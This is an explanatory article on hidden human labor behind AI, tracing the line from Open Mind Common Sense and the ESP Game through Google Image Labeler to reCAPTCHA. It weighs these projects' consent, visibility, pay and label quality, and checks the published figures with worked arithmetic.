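# Hidden human labor in AI: from CAPTCHAs and labeling games to paid feedback

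## What is hidden human labor in AI, and why was it needed?

Hidden human labor in artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that people do to build, check or stand in for a computer system that its users assume is automatic. People have typed distorted words into web forms to prove they were human, guessed labels for pictures in an online game, sorted photographs for a cent or two apiece, and rated the answers of chatbots. In each case, someone else kept the answers and used them, most often to build software that could make the same kind of judgment without help. A *contributor* is anyone, paid or unpaid, whose judgment goes into such a system. A *data worker* is a contributor who is paid to label, write or rate.

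### Why a learning system needs people's answers

Suppose a programmer wants software that can tell whether a photograph contains a car. A rule for this is hard to write by hand. Cars have four wheels, but a photograph from the side shows two and a close-up of the hood shows none, and a rule loose enough to accept all of these would also accept trucks and lawnmowers. Machine learning uses examples instead. The programmer collects, say, 1,000 photographs, and somebody marks each one "car" or "no car". That answer is a *label*, a description or category that a person attaches to an item to train or test a system.

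The programmer then sets 200 photographs aside and uses the other 800 as *training data*. Each training example is a pair (x, y) of a photograph x and its label y, and a learning algorithm looks for a function f such that f(x) equals y as often as possible. The programmer then tests f on the 200 held-back photographs to see whether it has learned something general about cars or has only memorized the other 800. This is supervised learning, which *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) described as the most widely used kind of machine learning in both research and industry.

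*Ground truth* is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. In the car example, it is whatever the labeler typed, even if that was wrong. If the labeler mislabeled 10 of the 200 test photographs, a program that labeled every photograph correctly would score 95 percent, and a program that had learned the labeler's mistakes could score higher. Labelers also aren't necessarily experts. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a five-year study of online task workers in the United States and India, describes a stay-at-home father named Justin who labeled pictures of furniture for image search. He had never heard of a "camelback couch" and had to look the terms up on Google before he could answer.

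When many people answer the same question, their agreement can determine which answer is treated as correct. The computer scientist David Stork described one such procedure in *Method and apparatus for open data collection* (Stork, 2005), a patent filed in 2000. In one example, 65 percent of respondents read a handwritten stroke as a small "l" and 24 percent as a capital "I". The system stops collecting answers once one answer passes a threshold, such as 70 percent, or enough people have replied, such as 100. The stroke can therefore enter the database as an "l" even though about a third of respondents did not read it that way and nobody has asked the person who wrote it. The system also rates contributors by how often their answers match the final ones, and gives more weight to the later answers of those who match more often. This helps catch careless answers, but it also lowers the rating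 of anyone who is right when the majority is wrong.

People had to supply the labels because no program could label pictures reliably, and one that could would have made the training data unnecessary. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) explained that image search software guessed a picture's contents from the text around it, which was often scarce or misleading. The only way to get precise descriptions was to have people write them, which was tedious and therefore very expensive. Stork had likewise complained that data was the limiting factor in machine learning in general, and that researchers were spending their own time supplying it.

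Labeling remained expensive even with cheaper labor because the quantities grew. Tubaro and colleagues give prices of one or two cents for categorizing an image, less than a dime for drawing a box around an object, and a few dollars for assigning every pixel to part of the picture. They also quote the founder of a labeling company, who saw customers begin to ask for tens of millions of items at once when deep learning, which uses many-layered networks, took hold. Ten million simple labels would cost $300,000 at one cent each with three people checking every image. Outlining ten million images pixel by pixel would cost $20 million at two dollars per image, before any checking.

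Some methods don't need labels. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabeled data, and today's chatbots get much of their training from ordinary text. But developers still rely on people to judge which outputs are good, most prominently in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences.

Gray and Suri doubt that the need will ever run out. They argue that each task engineers automate creates a harder one that people must do first, a pattern they call the paradox of automation's last mile. In the market that Tubaro and colleagues studied, software could tell a dog from another animal by 2020, and customers had moved on to buying pixel-accurate outlines. This is good evidence that demand shifted as the technology improved. Both works also claim, in some form, that demand will last, but the evidence for that is weaker because it is a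 forecast about systems nobody had yet built.

### Building a system and standing in for one

Tubaro and colleagues divide the human work behind AI products into *preparation*, *verification* and *impersonation*. They studied French technology companies and task workers in 2017 and 2018, using interviews, platforms' own publicity and 908 questionnaire responses. Preparation means producing or labeling data before a system exists. Respondents had, for example, read sentences aloud for voice assistants. Verification means checking the output of a system already in use. One interviewee spent six months listening to recordings of a few seconds each and correcting a voice assistant's transcripts of them, so that engineers could improve the software. Impersonation means doing the job that the software supposedly does. A former intern told the researchers about a start-up that advertised automated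 luxury travel recommendations and sent all the work to people in Madagascar.

Preparation and verification build or improve a system, while impersonation replaces it. The same work can do both, however. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months, then had data scientists turn the patterns they had noticed into code. Google's restaurant-booking assistant, Duplex, still relied on human callers for up to a quarter of its calls in May 2019, and those calls helped to train it. A workable test is whether the developer keeps a person's answer and uses it to change the software. If so, that person was helping to build the system, whatever else they were doing. Most of the work from labeling games to paid chatbot ratings helped to build systems in this way.

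### Three ways to hide the work

Sometimes contributors do not know that they are working. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked, "what if people labeled images without realizing they were doing so?" Their answer was the ESP Game, in which two strangers scored points by typing the same word for a picture.

In other cases the contributors know they are working, but the product's users do not know the contributors exist. In 2019, news reports that people were listening to conversations with voice assistants caused a public outcry. The transcriber whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed was already doing that job in 2018. Gray and Suri describe how Uber's software suspends a driver's account when the driver's selfie does not match the photograph on file, and a worker on another company's platform then compares the two pictures under a time limit. By their figures, this happened about 13,000 times a day in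 the United States, and neither driver nor passenger had any sign that a worker was involved.

Contributors may also not know who they are working for or what the work is for. On many crowd platforms, websites where people do small paid tasks for others, workers know nothing about the person or company posting a task beyond the task's description. Some of the French workers marked roads and tracks in photographs and recorded whether the ground was sand or pebbles. Some thought this was for a video game, and others thought it was for a census of racetracks. Another worker, asked to circle tomatoes in pictures of salads, could not see how this would be useful to anyone. People who post tasks may know little about the workers, too. IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* notes that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd platform that opened in 2005, identifies its workers by number. When Gray asked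 people who posted tasks what they knew about the workers, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

These conditions do not always occur together. Justin knew that he was working but had only a two-sentence description of the task, and people searching for couches did not know he was involved. A volunteer can know exactly what a project is for and still be unknown to everyone who uses the result.

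### "Invisible work" and "ghost work"

Sociologists had terms for some of this before crowd platforms existed. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, an article for designers of software that helps groups work together, Star and Strauss (1999) argued that no work is visible or invisible by nature. Observers see work through indicators, such as strained muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count is open to negotiation. Their cases include domestic service, where an employer may treat the worker as a "non-person", and background work that people stop noticing. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, summarizes the article as describing three situations in which only the product is visible, only the worker is visible, or neither is.

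The idea applies well to AI because it draws attention to who is looking and what they can see. But it doesn't account for contributors who may not know they are working. An unnoticed cleaner still knows she is cleaning, but someone who labels a picture while playing a game may not realize that this is work.

"Ghost work" is Gray and Suri's term for the paid, on-demand human labor that powers apps, websites and AI systems and that companies often hide on purpose. Gray told the journalist Karen Hao that a task arguably becomes ghost work when the seller presents it as involving no humans. The term conveys deliberate hiding better than "invisible work" does, but because it describes a form of employment, it leaves out unpaid contributors, including players of labeling games and users who click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss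 recent work, observed that Gray and Suri sometimes apply the term to all sorts of platform workers, although its core meaning is unseen support for AI. It also does not distinguish making training data, as Justin did, from doing a task the software could not, as the person comparing two photographs of a driver did.

### Consent, visibility and pay

Neither term implies that an arrangement was fair or unfair, and people who agree that work was hidden can still disagree about whether it was exploitation. Three narrower measures, each with a question to ask of the evidence, make the cases easier to compare.

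- Consent: did contributors know that their judgments would be used to build a system, and could they refuse at no great cost?
- Visibility: could contributors see the purpose of the work, and could others see that people had done it?
- Pay: what did contributors receive for an hour of their time, including the time that no task paid for?

Workers' consent depends on whether they can refuse as much as on whether they know what they are agreeing to. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe Amazon delivery drivers whose vans carry cameras that record their driving, and whose data helps train the system that watches them. The drivers sign a consent form, but their consent is neither informed nor free because, according to Williams and Miceli, the form does not describe them as training AI and they must sign it to get the job.

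Pay has to be measured by the hour because the price per task is a poor guide to earnings. Justin's time on Google was part of the job, but he wasn't paid for it. Joan, a Mechanical Turk worker in Houston, had learned over several years how to find enough tasks to earn about $40 in an average ten-hour day, or about $4 an hour.

Low visibility may also be one cause of low pay. The sociology article *Mechanisms of invisibility* (2017) argues that cultural, legal and spatial arrangements that obscure work also contribute to its economic devaluation. It is less certain that greater visibility would raise pay. Williams and Miceli, writing in a year of heavy press coverage of data workers, held that exposure would not be enough without changes to wages and working conditions.

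### An earlier model: the Open Mind Initiative

At least one earlier project had asked for this work openly, so hiding it was a choice. Stork, then chief scientist at a California laboratory of the electronics company Ricoh, proposed the Open Mind Initiative in 1999. It borrowed from open-source software, which programmers write together and give away. Specialists would contribute algorithms, developers would contribute tools, and ordinary internet users, whom he called "e-citizens", would contribute training data. In Discover's *Common Sense on a Chip*, Stork estimated that Americans had wasted 10 trillion mouse clicks on computer solitaire, and invited them to teach a computer instead.

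The best-documented branch was Open Mind Common Sense, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its website asked visitors for facts so obvious that nobody writes them down. Given the story "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor," people supplied sentences such as "People with colds sneeze." In *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, Singh (2002) reported about 400,000 pieces of knowledge from about 8,000 users, or some 50 each, and the project put the data online for anyone to download. About a third of the material did not yet fit any pattern the researchers had defined, so the raw count overstates what a program could readily use. The English part of the collection grew to over a million sentences, according to Havasi, a co-founder, who recalls the method in *Open Mind Common Sense* as "harnessing the power of bored people on the internet."

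Open Mind Common Sense does well on the consent test. Its volunteers came to a site that stated its purpose, and they could leave whenever they liked. The project openly disclosed in its publications where the knowledge came from. Contributors were unpaid but could use the resulting database as freely as anyone else. Stork's patent, which Ricoh owned, covers a similar scheme and lists possible rewards: published names, lotteries, money, frequent flyer miles, and even a learning system set up as a game. So the idea of using games to gather training data already existed, in a design where people first said they wanted to take part.

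Von Ahn and Dabbish called their project similar in spirit to Open Mind, but they wanted labels for most of the images on the web and did not expect volunteers to provide that many. Their doubt was reasonable given the record of Open Mind Common Sense, although typing one word for a picture is quicker than writing a sentence. At 50 contributions per person, labeling a hundred million pictures once each would have taken two million volunteers.

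## How did a game get people to label images for free?

Luis von Ahn was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University when he put the ESP Game online in August 2003. He and Laura Dabbish did not want to rely on volunteers, so they made labeling a by-product of a game people would play for fun. "We're trading entertainment for labour," von Ahn told the BBC in Saini's *Solving the web's image problem* (2008).

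### How a round worked

A server started new games every 30 seconds and paired the waiting players at random. Partners did not know who the other was and could not message each other, so they shared only a picture. Each typed guesses at what the other was typing. Once both had typed the same string, they scored points and moved on to the next picture. They had two and a half minutes for up to 15 pictures, with a large bonus for finishing the set, and could skip a hard picture if both pressed "pass".

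In von Ahn and Dabbish's example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown". The other types "handbag" and then "purse". Both have now typed "purse", though at different moments, so it becomes a label for the picture.

The next pair to see that picture would find "purse" on a list of *taboo words*. They could not enter it, its plural or any phrase containing it. The list grew with each new label, up to six words on the screen. Von Ahn and Dabbish wanted several labels per picture, and they expected later ones to be more specific because pairs tended to agree first on general words such as "man" or "picture". When pairs kept passing on a picture, the game dropped it for several months, then brought it back because the words people use for a picture change. Von Ahn and Dabbish give the example of a photograph of Michael Jackson that might once have drawn "superstar" and later "criminal".

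The designers could also require more than one pair of players to agree on a word before it counted as a label. They called the required number of pairs the "good label threshold" and discussed values as high as 40, but the version they ran required only one.

The game needed two players, but at first there was often only one person online. The server therefore recorded every guess and its timing, and replayed one player's guesses from an earlier game as the lone player's partner. These sessions also produced labels. Matching the word the original pair had agreed on made that label more trustworthy, while matching any other recorded guess gave the image a new label.

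### Why a match between strangers counted as evidence

The instructions were to "think like each other," with no mention of describing the picture. But two strangers who cannot communicate share little besides the picture, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it. Von Ahn and Dabbish concluded that a word two players agree on independently is probably a meaningful label.

A label is more likely to be right when more pairs agree on it. Suppose each pair has at least an even chance of being right, and pairs make their mistakes independently. The chance that n pairs are all wrong is then at most 1/2ⁿ, which is one in two for one pair (X = 1), one in eight for three, and about one in a thousand for ten. This bound may not hold if pairs tend to make the same mistake. If many people mistake Saturn for Jupiter, for example, pair after pair will agree on "Jupiter".

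Players could also deliberately coordinate their answers, for instance by all agreeing to type "a" for every picture. Random pairing made two such players unlikely to meet, and the server did not pair players with the same internet address. The designers could also watch the average time pairs took to agree. A sudden drop would suggest that many players were coordinating, and the designers could respond by pairing many players with recordings of people who hadn't known about the plan.

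Some users tried to beat these defenses after Google launched a licensed version, Google Image Labeler, in September 2006. In a WebmasterWorld forum thread, netchicken1's *New Google image labeler* (2006), one member suggested that everyone type "snark pic" for every picture during the same 15 minutes. Another member tried it and found nobody else doing it. The member who suggested it then learned from a talk by von Ahn that the system also used check questions, which are pictures with known labels that expose anyone typing nonsense.

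Within a month, however, players were matching on words such as "carcinoma", "congenita" and "forbearance" for unrelated pictures. Random pairing kept cheaters from choosing each other, but Google's version showed players their partner's guesses after each round, so anyone who noticed the strange words could start using them without planning it beforehand. Google had filtered the words out by February 2007.

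### The first four months

Between August 9 and December 10, 2003, 13,630 people played the ESP Game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. That is about four labels per image and 93 per player, nearly twice what the average volunteer contributed to Open Mind Common Sense. More than 80 percent of the players played on more than one day.

A few people did much of the labeling. Von Ahn and Dabbish counted 33 players who had each played more than 1,000 games, or over 50 hours. At the average labeling rate, those 33 would have helped produce about 320,000 matches, roughly a quarter of the total, assuming they were rarely paired with each other.

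Since players were trying to score points, not to describe pictures, von Ahn and Dabbish ran three tests of the labels:

- They chose ten labels at random from those attached to more than eight images, including "car", "smiling" and "Witherspoon", and searched for each. All the images they retrieved made sense for the label.
- They asked 15 people who had not played to type six words describing each of 20 images. For every image, at least one of these people had typed at least five of the game's six labels, counting each label separately. The group's three most common words were always among the game's labels.
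- They showed another 15 people 20 images with six labels each. On average, these people would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and thought 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

These tests are good evidence that players were not mostly matching on nonsense, but they are too small to give a precise error rate. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen images fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For ten search terms, the figure is 26 percent. The 20 images were also drawn only from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels, not from the whole game, and pairs probably found it easier to keep agreeing on those images. The second test was lenient because 15 people typed six words each, which gave every label up to 90 chances to match.

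### The 31-day forecast

Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that 5,000 people playing continuously could label every image in Google's index, then 425 million, in 31 days. Five thousand players make 2,500 pairs, and the average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute:

2,500 pairs × 3.89 labels × 1,440 minutes ≈ 14 million labels a day

At that rate, 425 million labels take a little over 30 days. Six labels per image would take about six months.

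The arithmetic is right, but the forecast depends on having 5,000 players at all hours. Von Ahn and Dabbish thought this reasonable because they had found more than 100,000 people on each of three large gaming sites one weekday afternoon, and a typical game there had well over 5,000 players at a time. Their own game was far smaller. In its first four months it collected about 10,300 labels a day, roughly what two pairs would produce by playing around the clock. At that rate, labeling every image once would have taken more than 110 years.

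By July 2008 the game had grown to 200,000 players and more than 50 million labels, according to its developers, but the forecast's 5,000 constant players would have produced that many labels in under four days. People labeled quickly enough once they were playing, but there were never enough players. Saini gives higher totals of a million registered users and 100 million labeled pictures, and says only a fifth of those users played regularly. She quotes von Ahn's explanation that no game appeals to everyone.

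### Players converged on obvious words

The three tests checked whether the labels were correct. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) examined how much information the labels added, and argued that the rules pushed players toward obvious words. A player who recognizes an oak has little reason to type "oak", because a stranger is much more likely to type "tree" or "green". In their sample of about 14,500 images from Google Image Labeler, 81 percent of the images labeled "guy" were also labeled "man". More than a tenth of all taboo words were colors.

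To show how predictable the labels were, they wrote a program that played without looking at the picture. It saw only the set T of taboo words, and it ranked each possible next word t by

P(t | T) ∝ P(t) × ∏ P(s | t), taken over every word s in T.

Here P(t) is how common the word t is among all labels, and P(s | t) is how often the word s was already on an image's list when players added t. For example, when the taboo words were "car" and "suv", the program tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck".

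The program played 205 games with human partners and found a match on 69 percent of the 1,335 images in them. It matched on 81 percent of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word, which implies a match on only about one in ten of the rest. So the first label was hard to guess without looking at the picture, but later labels were easy. Von Ahn and Dabbish had introduced the taboo list to draw out more specific words, but the program also used it to choose its guesses.

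This weakens the case for treating agreement as evidence, because partners shared the taboo list and a sense of which words people usually type, as well as the picture. The program's matches could still be right, since its human partner had seen the picture and typed the same word, but a match doesn't prove that both players had looked.

Players noticed the problem too. One WebmasterWorld member recognized Pope Benedict XVI in a picture but scored only after trying "pope". By 2007 Google had begun awarding between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but Robertson and colleagues found that these scores were only weakly related to how rare the words were. They proposed awarding points in proportion to −log₂ p, where p is the predicted probability of the word, so that "red" would earn little for a sunset and more for a face. Their data suggest this might have worked, because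 players' guesses became less predictable the longer they kept typing for a picture, but an early match on an easy word ended the guessing.

How much the objection matters depends on what the labels are for. Robertson and colleagues were thinking of image search, where Microsoft's engine already returned 150 million results for "car", so one more was of little use. But a researcher training software to recognize cars needs many pictures with exactly that label.

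### Peekaboom and the later games

Such a researcher might also need to know where the car is in the picture, which a one-word label doesn't show. *Peekaboom*, by von Ahn, Liu and Blum, describes a second game meant to collect this information for training and testing computer vision software. One player, "Boom", sees a picture and a word from the ESP Game. The other, "Peek", starts with a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks on the picture, Peek sees a small circle of it and tries to guess the word. After a correct guess, they swap roles. By mid-2006, less than a year after the game's release, nearly 30,000 people had played and Peek had guessed correctly about two million times.

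The check here differs from the one in the ESP Game because Peek has to guess the word from what Boom reveals. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) points out that a correct guess means the revealed area is probably the right one, and that Boom has a reason to reveal as little as possible. Boom may therefore reveal only part of an object. If a cat's face is enough for Peek to type "cat", the body stays hidden, so the designers combined the areas from many games to work out which pixels belonged to an object.

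By 2008 von Ahn's group had a website of such games, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Games with a Purpose* introduced to the public. Players of Verbosity supplied common-sense facts, as Open Mind's volunteers had done. Players of Matchin chose the more appealing of two pictures so that search engines could one day rank images by appeal.

### What players knew

The purpose of the ESP Game was public from its first months, although von Ahn and Dabbish had imagined people labeling images "without realizing they were doing so". By October 2003, a page on the game's website said that players could label all the images on the web within weeks if the game became as popular as other games. That year the Associated Press reported that von Ahn hoped search engines would adopt the labels. The technology blog Techdirt filed its post, *Researchers Hope Online Game Will Help With Image Searches*, under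 "how-to-get-free-labor dept". In May 2004, a player wrote in Thoughtcrumbs' *ESP game* that the aim was to label the whole web in thirty days.

Still, people could play without knowing this. According to the rules that a WebmasterWorld member copied from the site in 2006, the goal was to guess what your partner was typing, and your partner was "another player". The rules didn't mention labels or recordings, so some people may have played a round with a recording without knowing it.

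Journalists disagreed about how many players understood that they were labeling images. Sohn, in *Games with a Purpose*, an article for children, wrote that players "don't know that they're helping out", but added that she had played without guilt because she knew every match became a label. In the Wall Street Journal, Gomes (2007), in *Computer Scientists Pull a Tom Sawyer To Finish Grunt Work*, joked about scientists who "trick unsuspecting Web users", possibly including children, then conceded that nothing nefarious was going on. The players who wrote about the game had usually read about it too, so their accounts are poor evidence of what other players understood.

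The ESP Game does well on the refusal part of the consent test, since anyone could close the window and lose only points. It does less well than Open Mind on the knowledge part. Von Ahn doesn't seem to have thought this difference was important. In 2008 he told Carnegie Mellon's website that the games' usefulness "shouldn't matter to the players" because the games were so much fun.

### Google Image Labeler

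Google was more direct about the game's purpose. It licensed the game, as von Ahn confirmed to Search Engine Watch in *Google Images Labeler*, and gave it a new name that showed what it was for. Google called it "a fun way to help us organize all the images on the Web", according to Neowin's *google asks surfers for help*, and thanked players after each round for improving its search results. Techdirt, in *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help*, found the name dull, and one commenter there thought that advertising its purpose had ruined the game.

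People played Google's version of the game even though they knew they were labeling images. Within days, a WebmasterWorld member marveled at players with more than a million points. Another had just given Google an hour for "meaningless arbitrary points" and expected to be back for more. Google's fame makes it hard to compare its audience with that of the original game, but Google didn't need to hide the purpose to get plenty of people to label pictures for free.

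Some people doubted that the exchange was fair. In Slashdot's *Google Image Labeler* (2006), a discussion on a technology news site, one reader recalled that Amazon had paid three cents for identifying pictures through Mechanical Turk, and another predicted a lawsuit for back wages. A third did not mind doing "work" for Google so long as it was entertaining and helped people find things. The University of Washington's *Collaborative Games* summarizes a study by Nassim Jafarinaimi, who found a similar range of views in what players and critics wrote online. Some played for fun, out of addiction or for a good cause, others refused because they considered the game exploitative, and some played to break it. Jafarinaimi criticized the design for treating people as interchangeable parts, much as an assembly line does.

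Players would have earned little even if they had been paid. Pairs in the ESP Game produced an average of 233 labels an hour, or about 117 per player. At three cents a label, each player would have earned about $3.50 an hour, and all the labels from the first four months would have cost about $38,000. Running such games also cost money, and *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* notes that a game can be expensive to design, deploy and maintain.

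Google closed Image Labeler in September 2011. The following February, Search Engine Roundtable's *Addictive Google Image Labeler Game Gone* (2012) reported that users were pleading for its return. Von Ahn had told Gomes in 2007 that human labeling was a stopgap and that, with a research breakthrough, computers might make it unnecessary within 20 years. Software learned to recognize everyday objects within that time, but developers kept asking people for labels.

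Google brought Image Labeler back in 2016 in a less game-like form. Users picked a category and said whether each picture belonged in it, so they were checking labels instead of inventing them. According to a Google help page, the answers help verify labels on images used to train machine-learning models for products such as Photos and Image Search. Google also shares some of the verified labels in Open Images, a collection that anyone can use. Most of the ESP Game's labels never became public in this way, but the blog post *ESPgame and image labeling* offered machine-learning researchers a set of 67,000 images with 358,000 labels.

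## How did reCAPTCHA turn a security check into transcription and labeling?

The ESP Game never had enough players. Von Ahn's next project avoided this problem by attaching the work to something people already had to do. Many websites made visitors type a few distorted characters before they could buy concert tickets or open an email account. In 2007 von Ahn's group at Carnegie Mellon launched reCAPTCHA, which replaced those characters with words from old books that software had failed to read, and saved what people typed.

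### The test and the "wasted" seconds

A *CAPTCHA* is a test that a computer can create and grade but, ideally, cannot pass. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Software picks some characters and shows the visitor a distorted picture of them. It can check the answer because it chose the characters. The test keeps out programs that buy tickets in bulk for resale or open millions of email accounts to send spam.

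A program can attempt a CAPTCHA again and again, so even a low success rate is a problem. *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper in *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes the convention that no program should pass more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Von Ahn had helped develop these tests in 2000 and was pleased with their success until he worked out how much time they took. People were typing about 200 million CAPTCHAs a day, at about ten seconds each. "Humanity as a whole is wasting 500,000 hours every day," he told the Christian Science Monitor in 2009 (*reCaptcha*). At that rate, people spent as many hours on CAPTCHAs in two weeks as it took to build the Empire State Building, which he put at 7 million. The daily count was a rough estimate, and two years earlier, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Stop Spam. Read Books*, he had put it at 60 million or more.

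The seconds people spent on CAPTCHAs did keep programs out, so "wasted" is not quite the right word. Von Ahn's point was that every puzzle made a person do something no computer could do, and then nobody kept the result. With reCAPTCHA, visitors would still spend the same few seconds, but somebody else would get a transcription from their work.

### How people's answers became votes

The first organization to benefit from reCAPTCHA was the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that puts scanned books online for free. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns photographs of pages into text, but it failed to recognize about 20 percent of the words in older books with faded ink. Two typists working independently could get more than 99 percent right, but they were too expensive for all but the most important documents.

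reCAPTCHA ran two OCR programs on each page and compared their output. It marked a word as "suspicious" if the programs disagreed or if the word was not in an English dictionary. This worked well as a filter. At least one program had misread about 96 percent of the suspicious words, while both had correctly read 99.74 percent of the others. Only the suspicious words went to people.

But a suspicious word could not serve as a test by itself, because nobody knew the right answer. Each puzzle therefore showed two words in random order, the unknown word and a *control word* whose answer was already known. In von Ahn and colleagues' example, the unknown word is "morning" and the control word is "overlooks". Anyone who typed "overlooks" correctly passed as human, and the system recorded their other answer as a plausible reading of the unknown word. The control word was a check question, which paid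 crowd platforms also use. It worked best if people couldn't tell which word was which, since anyone who could tell could type nonsense for the unknown word and still pass. Both programs had also failed to read the control words, which probably made the two harder to tell apart.

The system then counted votes. Each person's answer was worth 1 and each program's original guess was worth ½, and a spelling needed at least 2½ votes to win. Suppose that one program had read "morning" correctly and the other had read "moming". Now suppose instead that both had got it wrong, with "moming" and "mornlng". The votes for "morning" would add up as follows:

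| | One program read "morning" | Neither program did |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone types | ½ | 0 |
| After the first person | 1½ | 1 |
| After the second person | 2½, accepted | 2 |
| After the third person | not needed | 3, accepted |

When the first three people agreed on a spelling that neither program had found, the word also became a control word for later visitors. When people disagreed, the system showed the word to more people. It discarded a word as unreadable if six people asked for a different puzzle before any spelling had won. One person's answer could never settle a word, because it had only 2 votes even when both programs agreed with it. Two people were enough for 68 percent of the words and three for another 18 percent.

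Agreement was better evidence here than in the ESP Game, where partners could match by guessing common words from the taboo list. reCAPTCHA users saw only the word itself, distorted differently each time. They could still make the same mistake, so von Ahn and colleagues used software to correct predictable errors afterwards. If three people misread a faded word in the same way and neither program had suggested that reading, the mistake would become a control word, and the system would reject visitors who read it correctly.

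Von Ahn and colleagues also considered sabotage. A program that guessed at random would have to get three control words right to plant one false answer. With more than 100,000 possible control words, the chance of that was about one in 10¹⁵. This calculation does not cover people who could pass the test and agreed to type the same wrong word.

### How accurate was it, and how much did it produce?

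To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 articles from the New York Times archive, published in five different years between 1860 and 1970. Of the 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong (99.1 percent accuracy), while a standard OCR program got 3,976 wrong (83.5 percent). The professionals' transcripts, meant as the ground truth, originally contained 189 errors. The researchers found errors in the transcripts by checking each word that differed from reCAPTCHA's output, so they would have missed any mistake that appeared in both.

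The 99.1 percent includes the easy words that software read without help. If about a quarter of the words were suspicious, as von Ahn and colleagues found in books, the easy words would account for roughly 50 of the 216 errors. The other 170 or so would be among about 6,000 suspicious words, for an accuracy of around 97 percent. People probably did better than that, because the most common errors occurred when OCR software divided the page into words incorrectly or missed words altogether.

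In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words, or about one word for every 2.7 puzzles. Von Ahn and colleagues equated this to transcribing 17,600 books, assuming that each book had 100,000 words and that a quarter of those words were suspicious. By mid-2008, the system was transcribing more than 4 million suspicious words a day, nearly 400 times the rate at which the ESP Game had collected labels in its first four months.

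They also calculated that matching this daily rate would take more than 1,500 full-time typists. Four million suspicious words a day correspond to 160 books, or 16 million words in total. Two typists would each have to copy every word, at 60 words a minute:

16 million words × 2 typists ÷ 3,600 words an hour ≈ 8,900 hours a day

That is about 62,000 hours over a seven-day week, or the work of 1,556 people at 40 hours each. This comparison overstates reCAPTCHA's contribution, because software had already read three quarters of the words these typists would copy. If they typed only the suspicious words, at the same speed, about 390 typists would be enough.

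The change took most users no extra time. In tests with 1,000 people each, a reCAPTCHA took an average of 13.1 seconds and a conventional CAPTCHA 13.5 seconds. In countries where English was not the main language, however, a reCAPTCHA took longer, 16.3 seconds against 13.9, and its words were often not in the user's own language. Users there also failed somewhat more often, with 92.6 to 96.9 percent of answers passing, depending on the country, compared with at least 97.1 percent in English-speaking countries.

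Websites had reason to adopt reCAPTCHA because it was free and harder to break than conventional CAPTCHAs. Programs that could read many conventional CAPTCHAs more than 90 percent of the time failed on every reCAPTCHA that von Ahn and colleagues gave them. Even a successful attack could have improved transcription. Control words resembled about 4 percent of the words in scanned books, so a program that solved half the puzzles could have raised OCR accuracy on those books by about two percentage points. Both the security of the puzzles and the usefulness of the answers depended on software being unable to read the words.

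### What Google did with the answers

Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009, when more than 100,000 websites used it. ABC News' *Google acquires Carnegie Mellon's anti-fraud tool* reported that the price was not disclosed. The announcement, *Teaching computers to read* (von Ahn and Cathcart, 2009), said that Google would use the technology to improve its own scanning of books and newspapers. The transcription work, which had begun for a nonprofit library, now also served Google's products. A computer science blog congratulated von Ahn in a post titled *You Will All Work for Google* (Computational Complexity, 2009). One user later sued Google over the unpaid transcription.

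Von Ahn and Cathcart also wrote that by typing the words, "crowds teach computers to read the scanned text." In the 2008 system, people had mostly done the reading for the software. Their answers went into the text of a book and were useful there even if no program learned from them. Teaching a program would mean using the answers as labels to improve the OCR software. The announcement did not explain how Google would do this, so the phrase is weak evidence that it did.

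From about 2012, the puzzles also asked people to transcribe house numbers from Street View, the collection of street-level photographs that Google had taken for its maps. According to SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm*, Google used the answers to match the photographs with addresses and make its maps more precise.

Google's software soon learned to read both kinds of puzzle. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues trained a neural network on tens of millions of street numbers. It read 91 percent of street numbers correctly. Leaving out the 11 percent of lowest-confidence readings raised its accuracy on the rest to 98 percent, about the same as a human operator's. Google used it to transcribe close to 100 million street numbers around the world,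 and it could process all the street number images from France in less than an hour. A similar network, trained on millions of CAPTCHA images, read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8 percent accuracy. In 2008, people had passed reCAPTCHA 96.1 percent of the time, although on different puzzles.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' account of the software that beat the test, the street-number labels came from operators who had typed in the numbers for an earlier Google project. The people known to have supplied labels were therefore employees or contractors. The paper doesn't name them, but it thanks "the entire operation team in India that did the labeling effort". A computer had generated the distorted-text puzzles, so Google presumably knew the answers already. The account doesn't support the conclusion that users had trained this software, though their answers may have helped to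 train other Google systems.

### From puzzles to behavior

By October 2013, Google was relying less on whether people could read the distorted text. Its software now analyzed how visitors behaved before, during and after the puzzle, according to *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you're human)* (Google, 2013). The letters had become "less … a test of humanity" and more a way to prompt behavior that the software could analyze. Visitors who seemed human got easy puzzles made of numbers, while suspected bots got much harder puzzles.

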